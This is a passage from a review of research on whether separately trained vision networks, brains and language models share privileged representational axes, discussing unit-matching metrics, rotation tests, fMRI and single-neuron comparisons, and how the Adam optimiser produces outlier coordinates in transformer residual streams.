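In a third experiment, Brown and colleagues tested how much the early layers matter. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the matching score significantly, both in ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The scores are averaged over all layers, so if the average includes the frozen blocks, part of the rise comes simply from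 those blocks being identical. But the researchers also connected the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of the other, without reordering the units, and the combined network made fewer errors when the two networks shared frozen blocks.

If this effect is real, the axes of later layers depend partly on those of earlier ones, and small random differences near the input can lead two networks to develop different units in later layers. The shortcut connections that carry activations past each block could cause this by passing the early axes upwards. Brown and colleagues tested one version of this idea by removing the nonlinearity after each shortcut in ResNet20, which makes that path fully linear, and the results hardly changed.

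### Do the results conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare native axes with rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones and with a perfect match. Suppose two networks have a match score of 0.50 before training and, after training, score 0.40 in their native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The trained axes match better than random ones, as Khosla and Williams found, but they are far from identical and match less well than before training, as Brown and colleagues found. Both studies used the ResNet20 architecture, but only Brown and colleagues tested widened versions of it. At the narrowest width, they also found that training improved the match.

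The flat curve with width is only limited evidence against shared units. Suppose two networks draw their tuning curves at random from the same distribution, spread over d dimensions. With N units, the typical distance from a tuning curve to its nearest counterpart shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Using 32 times as many units cuts that distance by about 29% if d is 10, but by only 3% if d is 100. A nearly constant correlation is therefore expected if both networks draw a varied set of units from the same broad distribution. It does rule out a small, fixed set of unit types that every network learns, because such a set would produce close matches at any width.

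The same reasoning may explain why untrained networks match well. A random filter in ResNet20's first layer has only 27 weights (a 3-by-3 patch in three colours), and neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that its responses vary in far fewer than 27 ways. Random tuning curves are therefore much alike, and almost any unit has a fairly close match in another network. As training makes the units more specialised, their tuning curves become less alike. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla make the related point that early layers align well even before training because they already compute nearly linear functions of the image.

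Untrained networks could also pass the rotation test. If one records activations after an activation function that sets negative values to zero, every unit in an untrained network is a random filter with its negative part cut off. A rotated unit is a mixture of many such filters and can take either sign. Two cut-off filters will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a mixture, so rotation could lower the score even without training. A fall in the score therefore shows that two networks share something about their axes, but not that they learned it. Khosla and Williams tested only trained networks.

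The results still conflict on the effect of training. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla report that their untrained networks scored lower than the trained ones on every metric, including one-to-one matching, whereas Brown and colleagues found the opposite at most widths. Width cannot explain the difference, because the layers of ResNet18 and ResNet50 are at least as wide as those of a ResNet20 widened four times. But the studies also used different image sets and scoring methods. Brown and colleagues average over all layers, while Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla score each layer separately and find that training makes the largest difference in deep layers. Either the images or the scoring could be responsible, but the studies differ in too many respects to tell which.

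### Convergence over training and on unfamiliar images

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla also found that most of the eventual alignment between networks appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy peaked. They then showed trained networks 17 sets of altered images, such as photographs redrawn in an artistic style. Early layers stayed closely aligned, but deeper layers diverged, especially on the sets where the networks were least accurate.

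Both experiments used the Procrustes score, so they compared the networks' geometry rather than their individual units. Poor Procrustes alignment limits how well units can match, so the deep layers' units presumably match less well on altered images. But good alignment doesn't guarantee that units match. Even if the geometry settles in the first epoch, the axes could settle then, later or never.

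The timing has become part of a dispute about why networks converge. The contravariance principle holds that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve them must end up alike. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla argue that early convergence is evidence against this principle and suggests that shared images and architecture are the cause instead. *Contravariance Theory* nevertheless cites their study to support its own version of the principle, because layers at similar depths correspond and unit-matching scores exceed chance. For units, the timing result supports neither side over the other.

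### Shared units in vision transformers

The clearest negative result comes from vision transformers. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared the class token, a vector that collects information from all the image patches, in networks trained from different starting weights. A random rotation did not detectably change the unit-matching score in any layer, even though the two networks had similar geometry.

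Vision transformers may still have shared units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden units inside each block, which pass one by one through an activation function. The class token is part of the running vector to which each block adds its output, and no activation function acts directly on that vector's coordinates. The two results are therefore compatible, and a network may have shared axes in some parts but not in others.

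Dravid and colleagues count "Rosetta Neurons", a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which searched for units shared across vision models. In the 2026 version, two units qualify if each is the other's most correlated unit in the opposite network. Dravid and colleagues generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), passed them through image-recognition models, and matched the generator's units with the recognition models' units. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and had very different training objectives, such as matching images with captions or filling in missing patches.

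Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all units. The count grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had very few, and the number did not consistently increase with size.

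That last finding need not contradict Brown and colleagues, because the two measures capture different things. If the units of an untrained network are all rather alike, each can correlate well with many units in another network without matching any one of them in particular. The average correlation would then be high, but there would be few mutual best matches. Counting mutual best matches also has a weakness, because two units can be each other's best match without being very similar.

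To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. The most useful features each get a unit nearly to themselves, so they recur across networks. The rest are mixed together within units, and the mixtures differ from one network to the next. If a feature's usefulness falls with its rank r as r^(−β), the number of units shared across networks grows as N^(1/β), and the measured powers correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model fits the counts, but they did not independently measure how usefulness falls with rank.

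Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, hypothesise that two networks can represent the same features but combine them differently in their units. This would interfere with soft matching and other measures that predict one network's units from another's. A low score would then understate how many features the networks share, though it would still correctly indicate that their units differ.

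## Do brains and vision or hearing networks share axes?

Two image classifiers with the same training set and activation function have obvious reasons to develop similar units. A brain has much less in common with them, since its cells communicate in spikes and it learns from years of seeing and hearing instead of a fixed set of photographs. If its axes still matched those of an artificial network, the match could hardly be due to a quirk of one training method.

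In their full study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Khosla and colleagues looked for shared axes in several kinds of brain data and in deep convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense.

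The procedure, which de Varda and colleagues also applied to language models, is a rotation test that matches each unit with its best partner and scores the pairs on new stimuli. Khosla and Williams had criticised such matching for making wide layers look similar to everything, but this matters less here because rotation doesn't change the number of units. Width raises the scores both before and after rotation, so the difference between them is still informative.

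According to de Varda and colleagues, native axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in perceptual cortex and convolutional networks than in language models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different stimuli and recordings, and it doesn't mean that sensory axes are close to optimal.

Khosla and colleagues stress that the networks developed these axes without the meanings that people attach to them. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* explains why this matters. Parts of the human visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places or food, which might reflect how important those things are to people, yet networks given no information about that importance also contain units selective for one class of image. The argument has a limit, because people chose what to photograph, so human interests still have some influence on a network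 trained on those images, even without labels.

### Active cells, wiring and generalisation

Khosla and colleagues also report that, with the privileged axes, fewer neurons need to be active, connections to later neurons require fewer resources, and the code generalises better "under biologically realistic constraints".

The bars example shows how the first two could arise. Its 45-degree rotation replaced the horizontal and vertical detectors with a difference signal and a total signal. Across the four stimuli, the original units produce four non-zero responses, while the rotated units produce six after a constant is added to keep the difference signal from going negative. A later cell that responds only when a horizontal bar is present needs one connection from the original units but two from the rotated ones.

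However, a later cell that reads out the number of bars needs two connections in the original axes and only one after the rotation. Whether certain axes save wiring therefore depends on which readouts are considered. A claim that they do is convincing to the extent that those readouts resemble what later brain areas compute.

The advantage in generalisation depends even more on the constraints. Suppose a linear readout learns from examples, with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. Rotating the inputs does not change its predictions, because the weights can rotate with them and the sum of squares stays the same. Axes can affect such a readout only if it has a limit that depends on them, such as a cap on the number of connections or a rule that all weights must be positive. With a cap of ten connections, a readout could easily learn a distinction that one unit carries, but it might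 fail if a rotation had spread the distinction over a thousand units. The constraint is reasonable because real neurons have limited connections, but the benefit comes from the axes and the constraint together.

Work on the layout of the cortex gives some independent support for the importance of wiring. Margalit and colleagues (2024) developed a topographic network, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. It had shorter wiring between areas and more brain-like responses than models without spatial constraints. However, wiring length is different from the number of connections, and the study compared the network with other models, not with rotated copies of itself.

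Economy might explain why specialised cells are useful but not how they arise. Robinson (2025), in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons*, suggests that explanations of specialised neurons in brains may need to include learning and optimisation. If so, some specialisation could be a by-product of how a system learns, and a shared axis would not by itself be evidence of an advantage.

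### What a match between voxels means

Functional MRI (fMRI), a common source of human data in this field, measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. The scanner's grid therefore sets the native axes of an fMRI recording, so a match between two people's voxels is not a match between their neurons.

Two people could have almost perfectly matching voxels and hardly any matching neurons. Suppose all the neurons in one patch of cortex share a weak preference for faces, which accounts for 10% of the variance in each neuron's responses, and the other 90% is independent from cell to cell. If a second person has a similar patch, a neuron from one person and a neuron from the other correlate at only 0.1. But the averages of 100 neurons from each patch correlate at about 0.92, because averaging cancels most of what is particular to each cell. A real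 voxel averages over far more than 100 neurons, so the correlation between voxels would be even higher.

Shared voxel axes are still informative, because they imply that neurons with similar tuning cluster together and that clusters with similar preferences recur from person to person. If neighbouring neurons had unrelated tuning, every voxel would average over much the same mixture, and the voxel axes would differ little from rotated ones. A rotation-invariant metric cannot detect this millimetre-scale organisation of the cortex.

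Common anatomy could produce this agreement. The matching method uses only voxels' responses and ignores their locations, so it doesn't build in the agreement. But if development lays out visual areas the same way in everyone, corresponding patches receive similar inputs and may acquire similar preferences, whether or not the resulting axes suit the task.

Comparisons with artificial networks are valuable because a convolutional network has no blood vessels or cortical folds, so shared anatomy cannot explain why its units match voxels better before a rotation than after it. If the matching uses signed correlations, mostly positive responses in both the network and the brain could still explain part of the difference. Even without that problem, the result shows only that network units resemble the average preferences of patches of cortex. Testing whether they resemble individual neurons requires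 recordings from single cells.

### What single-cell recordings add

The clearest case is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Many of its neurons are tuned to orientation, and so are units in the early layers of image classifiers. *Contravariance Theory* describes this as an especially striking example of detailed brain structure emerging from the demands of a task alone. The match is between individual recorded neurons and artificial units, with no averaging over a patch of cortex.

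Higher visual areas are harder to judge, partly because "axis" has another meaning in that literature. Neuroscientists describe images by a list of features, which makes each image a point s in a feature space. A neuron has an axis code if its response rises steadily along one direction w in that space and ignores changes at right angles to it:

response = w·s + constant.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarises the best-known example, Chang and Tsao's work on face cells. They found that these cells encode a face's identity through roughly 50 shared axes spanning a space of faces, and that each cell responds in proportion to a face's position along them.

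Such a code is compatible with any native axes. If every neuron responds linearly, a weighted sum of neurons also responds linearly, along the weighted sum of their directions, so rotating a population of axis-coding cells produces another population of axis-coding cells. Rotated directions also span the space as well as the original ones, so spanning it is not evidence that the axes are privileged. Evidence for privileged axes would have to show that the cells' directions cluster around particular ones, or that the same directions recur in another animal more often than expected by chance.

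*Dual-feature selectivity* extends the idea to V4, an intermediate visual area. For each neuron that isn't highly selective, it defines an axis from the images that activate the neuron least to those that activate it most, and reports that responses change roughly linearly along this axis. The axes can combine colour, texture, curvature and object structure. The paper leaves to future work whether they reduce to a compact set shared by many neurons, which a rotation test would address.

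Recordings from the human temporal lobe provide comparable evidence. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* uses image features from a trained network to predict the response of each recording channel. Axis coding appeared in 41% of visually responsive channels in the left fusiform gyrus, 44% in the right, and 25% in the left inferior temporal gyrus. Some axes had a plain meaning, such as the change from natural to artificial objects in one fusiform channel and animacy in one inferior temporal channel.

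An axis with a plain meaning is better evidence than a linear response, because a random mixture of channels would be less likely to align with animacy. It is hard to say how much less likely without rotating the recordings and repeating the count. The percentages are also of channels, each of which may record more than one cell.

A cell's axis may change while it responds to a single image. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* fits a separate axis to each 20-millisecond window during the first 300 milliseconds after an image appears, and compares these with the axis for the whole response. As a control, it repeats the main analyses on the 126 most face-selective units of one AlexNet layer, each of which should have a single axis for both faces and other objects. If the code switches partway through the response, as the title states, the usual tuning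 curve (one average response per image) blends two codes. The cell might then match one network unit early in its response and another later, and fMRI is much too slow to separate the two codes.

Some network units seem to have no counterpart among recorded neurons, whichever axes are used. Researchers usually test how well a network predicts neurons. Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and their colleagues at York University also tested how well neurons predict the network, using 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 altered versions such as outlines and drawings. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the networks predicted primate neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' internal features. There was no such imbalance between one primate brain and another.

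If no weighted sum of the recorded neurons predicts a network unit, no single recorded neuron can match it either. Rotating the network doesn't help, because it only moves the unpredictable part into other units. Some of the missing features could be in cells that weren't recorded, since experimenters sample only a small number, but this is less likely because comparisons between brains don't show the same imbalance. A network and a brain area could therefore share some axes even if the network also has many features that the brain area lacks.

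### Which networks match which parts of the visual cortex?

Axis-sensitive metrics might also help researchers choose between models of the brain. Khosla and Williams tried this with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs, using 1,000 images that four participants each viewed three times.

Two earlier findings made Khosla and Williams suspect that the usual metrics were too permissive to detect real differences. First, networks trained to recognise objects had predicted responses in three processing streams of the visual cortex. The ventral stream is thought to support object recognition, but the lateral and dorsal streams are thought to support other functions, such as recognising actions, social perception and guiding movement. Second, vision transformers had predicted brain responses as accurately as convolutional networks, whose design is partly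 inspired by biology.

They took the penultimate layer of four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and a hybrid whose transformer receives intermediate feature maps from a ResNet50. They compared each layer with the high-level part of each stream using linear predictivity and soft matching. Linear predictivity fits a linear regression from network units to each voxel and scores it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. They fitted the regression weights on 70% of the images, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%.

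Linear predictivity gave similar scores to all combinations of network and stream. Under soft matching, however, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams.

This does not show that the difference lies in the axes. Linear predictivity ignores much more than rotations, and Khosla and Williams did not include a metric such as CKA or the Procrustes distance, which ignores less than linear predictivity but more than soft matching. The networks might differ in their geometry, which also affects soft matching, rather than in how their units are tuned. Rotating each network's responses and scoring them again would have separated the two explanations.

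The advantage of convolutional networks has other possible causes. The penultimate layer has 4,096 units in the standard AlexNet and 2,048 in the standard ResNet50, but 768 in ViT-B/16. A wider layer has more varied units and so more chances of a close match. Khosla and Williams describe separate test images for the regression but not for soft matching, so some of the soft matches may be accidental. The choice of transformer units may also matter. Researchers usually take the class token from the final layer, where Kapoor and colleagues found no sign of shared axes even between two transformers. Hidden units inside the transformer's blocks might match voxels better.

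The difference between streams is more reliable, because each network has the same width in every comparison. Noisier voxels in the lateral and dorsal streams would lower the soft matching scores, but they should lower linear predictivity too. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also finds that networks align clearly with the ventral stream and much more weakly with the other two. Its method, Sparse Component Alignment, breaks each stream's responses into a few dominant non-negative components, each capturing a sparse sub-population. A rotation would generally introduce negative values and change the components, so the method depends on the axes, although the components are groups rather than single units.

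### Does a metric that separates models measure something truer?

Khosla and Williams present soft matching's ability to distinguish models as a strength, and note that the results are "in line with our intuitive understanding" of the networks and the brain. But if the ventral stream's closer match with object classifiers is used to validate the metric, the metric cannot also be independent evidence for that closer match. Distinguishing models is also easy, since a metric that only counted the units in a layer would tell AlexNet from ViT-B/16 without measuring anything about how they represent images.

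A fairer test measures how reliably each metric recovers known groupings, such as networks from the same family or recordings from the same brain region. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) did this and found that RSA and linear CKA recovered model families and brain regions about as reliably as soft matching. A metric therefore doesn't need to be sensitive to individual axes to tell these groups apart. The advantage of soft matching on the Natural Scenes Dataset may be due more to the weakness of linear predictivity, which ignores many differences between representations, than to anything about single units.

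Khosla and colleagues claim in their later study that axis alignment reveals differences in how well models fit the brain that standard metrics detect poorly. This could still be true, because recognising a network's family is a different problem from ranking networks as models of a brain. Tuning might matter for the ranking even if geometry is enough to recognise the family. But a new ranking needs some check on whether it is correct.

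One such check is to simulate data for which the right answer is known. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each model and fitted all 20 models to them. A trustworthy procedure should select the model that produced the data, but the best-fitting model was sometimes a different one. Their study concerns linear fits to behaviour, but the same design would suit soft matching. One could generate artificial voxels from one network, with realistic noise and pooling, and test whether the metric identifies that network.

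Kar says that the parts of the networks that align with the brain also predict human behaviour better, which links brain alignment to something outside the metric. But the York study measured alignment by prediction, not by matching units. If units that closely match single neurons predicted behaviour better than equally predictable units without such a match, that would be much more direct evidence that axis-sensitive metrics measure something useful.

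### Using other brains as the standard

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how close a match to expect. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging models by the variability between individual brains. By this standard, a model should resemble one person's brain about as well as another person's brain does.

The choice of metric matters here because people have been found to share axes. Suppose two people's voxels have a soft-matching score of 0.40, which falls to 0.25 when one set is rotated. A network with random axes, but geometry as close to one person's as the other person's is, would match that person as well as the other person does under a rotation-invariant metric, but less well under soft matching. If people's axes were unrelated, there would be no reason to expect a network's axes to match anyone's.

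This standard is difficult to apply to single cells because recordings capture only a sample of each animal's neurons, which lowers the score between two animals even if their brains are alike. A network can be recorded completely, so it offers each neuron many more candidate partners than the second animal does. Under best-partner matching, the network could therefore score higher than the second animal without being more brain-like. The comparison would be fairer if it used a random sample of network units, equal in number to the neurons recorded in the second animal.

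*Representation biases* (2025) raises a deeper objection to treating agreement between brains as an upper bound. Representations can weight some features more heavily than others, regardless of how much those features contribute to a computation. Two people could score highly because they agree on the dominant features, even if they differ on the rest. The score would then overstate how similar their computations are. A network that matched only the dominant features could also reach the human standard, because the features it lacked would hardly affect its score.

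## Do language models have preferred axes?

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found no sign of shared axes in the class token of vision transformers, which is part of a running vector that no activation function acts on. Transformer language models have such a vector too, called the residual stream. For each token (a word or part of a word), the stream starts as an embedding, and each block of the network takes it as input and adds its output back. The residual stream should therefore be the part of a language model most likely to have arbitrary axes.

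### Why the axes should be arbitrary

Write the stream at one token as a column x. A block reads the stream through a weight matrix A, so it receives Ax, and it writes its output back through another matrix, B. Now rotate the stream to Rx, and replace every A with ARᵀ and every B with RB. Each block then receives

(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax,

exactly as before. The model makes the same predictions, although every coordinate of the stream has changed. The hidden units inside a block don't have this freedom, because each of them passes through an activation function.

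Transformers also rescale the stream before each block. RMSNorm, the most common method in recent models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. *ARO* (2026) points out that rotation doesn't change this size. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the weights can be prevented from absorbing a rotation by a separate gain for each coordinate in the rescaling step or by a frozen output matrix. After training, though, one can merge the gains into the next weight matrix.

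Engineers already use this freedom. In *QuaRot* (2024), Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues rotated the residual streams of LLaMA-2 models. The rotation did not change the models' output, and it made them easier to store in 4-bit numbers. The same freedom led many researchers to expect the axes to mean nothing. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), there is "little reason to expect features to align with the neuron basis" in the residual stream.

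### Outliers on the axes

The first evidence against this expectation came from work on compressing models. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should point in a random direction, and each of d coordinates should carry only about 1/√d of its size, or 3% in a stream with 1,280 coordinates.

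Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers. To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of one token's vector should look like Gaussian draws. Their kurtosis was in fact far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. (The test works in only one direction, since a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.)

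Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two possible causes of the heavy tails. The first was LayerNorm, an older rescaling step that subtracts the average over coordinates and gives each coordinate its own gain. When they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, the tails became heavier, if anything. The second was rounding error, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed the loss by less than training with a different random seed does.

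Their most informative experiment inserted a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks during training, so that the blocks' weights and the stream no longer shared coordinates. The heavy tails appeared in the blocks' coordinates, while the stream's coordinates had a kurtosis near 3. When every read and write had a different rotation, the tails almost vanished, so the outliers seem to require many layers working in the same coordinates. Both models trained as well as an ordinary one, so at this scale the special axes looked like an unnecessary side effect of training.

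### How Adam breaks the symmetry

That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual choice for transformers is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Each weight then changes by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore gets a proportionally larger step.

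For example, if two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients, so it moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates 2.83 and 1.41. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but this is now the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes.

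Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves the general version for models that multiply two weight matrices together, where rotating both leaves the product unchanged. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, respects this symmetry, as do the optimisers Muon and Shampoo. Adam and several relatives, including RMSProp and Lion, do not, because each applies a nonlinear operation to every coordinate separately. Adam, for example, squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. Adam does respect reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign, so it gives no reason for a feature to land on the same numbered coordinate in two models, and one still has to match units between them.

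Singh also tested this inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The test used copies of a model that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation within each head. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first training step, and by the end of training the relevant weight products differed by 56%. Because the rotations were within heads, the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show what happens in the residual stream.

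If the initial weights, architecture and optimiser favour no direction in the residual stream, training is equally likely to produce a given model or a rotated copy of it. Two separately trained models should then match no better in their native axes than in random ones. Adam breaks this symmetry, which removes that obstacle to shared axes but doesn't explain why features would line up with the axes, or why two models would put similar features there.

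### Tests with other optimisers

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not claim to have proved it. Training the same model with a different optimiser would test this. *S2D* (2026) summarises one such comparison, in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) exceeded 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

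In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They also built OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis of the residual stream | Perplexity |
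|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer training) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times longer training) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the best control because it trains about as fast and as well as Adam and differs only in its axes. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and a modified attention rule together cut the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 (excluding the first token) without raising perplexity.

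However, the low values in the table depend on two changes to the architecture: a single gain for all coordinates and an attention rule that lets a head attend to nothing. Kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate, and to 323 with ordinary attention. In the second case, the remaining outliers are mostly at the first token, which heads attend to when no other token is relevant.

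*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also found that both the optimiser and the architecture matter. Switching a small model from Adam to SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in axes learned from the gradients, reduced the paper's version of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1, from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers also reduced kurtosis. At 7 billion parameters, it peaked below 10 without those layers and exceeded 600 in a standard model. Scaling along the native axes is therefore a major cause of the outliers, but it doesn't always produce them, and they can appear without it.

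Newer optimisers could change whether models have preferred axes. Adam and its close variant AdamW are still dominant, according to *MUON+* (2026), but the Kimi and GLM models use Muon, which adjusts step sizes along the gradient matrix's main directions instead of weight by weight. These models still use some coordinate-wise updates. *MuonIO* (2026) notes that standard versions of Muon leave out the embedding and output layers, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as the usual substitute for embeddings. The embedding layer writes directly into the residual stream, so Adam could still favour the stream's axes there.

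These findings are about the size of activations, which is separate from tuning. A coordinate that is always at 50 is an extreme outlier, but its tuning curve is flat. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are roughly like this, because the same ones stand out whatever the input. So the outliers show that the axes differ from random ones, but they don't show that separate models put the same information on them.

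### Twelve models, one reference

De Varda and colleagues tested directly for shared tuning, using 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of LLaMA-3.2, three of Mamba, and one model each from Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The largest has 3 billion parameters. Mamba has a residual stream like the others, although it is not a transformer.

They recorded each model's residual stream for 627 sentences, averaging over the tokens of each sentence. They then used the rotation test with best-partner matching, ignoring the sign of the correlation, to compare Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average correlation between partners on held-out sentences was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The average gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was positive in all 12 pairs and almost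 the same at four different depths.

The two Pythia-160M models matched best, with a score of 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the other pairs' scores. Sharing an architecture therefore makes two models more similar, but that similarity doesn't depend noticeably more on their axes.

The gap of 0.021 is small. Squaring the two correlations suggests that a unit's best partner explains about 7% of its variance in the native axes and 6% in random ones. An effect this small might be compatible with the negative result for vision transformers, since a less sensitive test could easily have missed it.

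The consistency is impressive, but all 12 pairs include the same Pythia model, and unusual axes in that model could produce the gap in every pair. Several of its partners also come from one model family, so the 12 results are not independent. Comparing every model with every other would have been more convincing. The brain and feature comparisons are useful here because they don't involve a reference model.

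### Brain responses and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with fMRI recordings, taken from two experiments, of nine people reading the same sentences. They focused on the most reliable voxels in each person's language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond to language. Rotation lowered the average correlation between a voxel and its best-matching unit from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

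These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. The selected voxels' responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. Even so, a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.5 with responses averaged over three sessions, which were available for most participants. No single unit, in either set of axes, therefore accounts for most of what the voxels reliably respond to.

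The third comparison is with features that linguists and psychologists have defined. Some are yes-or-no labels, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a category fits ("caterpillars, and other insects" as opposed to "gems"). Others are ratings of 13,372 words, for example how strongly a word relates to vision or how pleasant its meaning is. The native axes did better than random ones on average for all five kinds:

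| Feature | Gap between native and random axes | Models with a positive gap | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

Among the grammar tasks, the effect tended to be larger for those about word forms, such as agreement and irregular participles, than for purely structural ones. Individual units may therefore carry more information about word forms than about sentence structure, though de Varda and colleagues used only one task from each of 12 broad classes.

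### How far are the native axes from the best ones?

The best rotation beats the native axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. For the features, however, the best rotation is a very demanding standard. With only one label to match, it points one axis along the direction that predicts the label best, so its score is about what a linear classifier could achieve using all the units together. A large gap shows that no single unit predicts the label as well as that classifier, which is unsurprising.

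De Varda and colleagues also fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks at once, and it scored almost as well as a separate rotation for each task, so the features don't each need their own incompatible set of axes. But the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, and even the smallest models have hundreds of axes, more than enough to give each feature its own.

A high score is harder to reach when comparing models, because a single rotation has to suit hundreds of target units. Even so, the best rotation scored far higher than the native axes there too. The native axes come closest to the best rotation's score on the brain data. When all language-responsive voxels are included, their score is about 35% of the way from that of random axes to that of the best rotation in both experiments.

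### Readouts and training

De Varda and colleagues also tested how widely information about each feature is spread over the units. They trained a linear readout with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights, then measured the kurtosis of the weights. High kurtosis means a few units have most of the total weight. In every model, readouts were more concentrated in the native axes than in randomly rotated ones, both for the labels and for the ratings.

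Since such a penalty favours no axes, the concentration must come from the representation. The native axes let a readout use fewer units, but they don't improve its predictions. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating each feature in a few units could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this. They also trained these readouts themselves, so the result doesn't establish that the model's own later layers read the features from the same few units.

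They compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training to find out when the axes become special, using five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Before training, the average gap was 0.003, which is not reliably different from zero. By the end it was 0.014 and had grown at all five sizes, with most of the growth after the first 60 billion tokens. The models therefore acquire the preference mainly through training, and late in it. These pairs also make it less likely that the main result is specific to one Pythia-160M model, though they all come from the Pythia family.

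In the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, geometric similarity measured by RSA rose throughout training, while the unit-matching score, which measures similarity in tuning, peaked early, dropped and only partly recovered. A researcher who tracked only the geometry would have concluded that the models being compared were steadily becoming more alike.

### Could the method create the effect?

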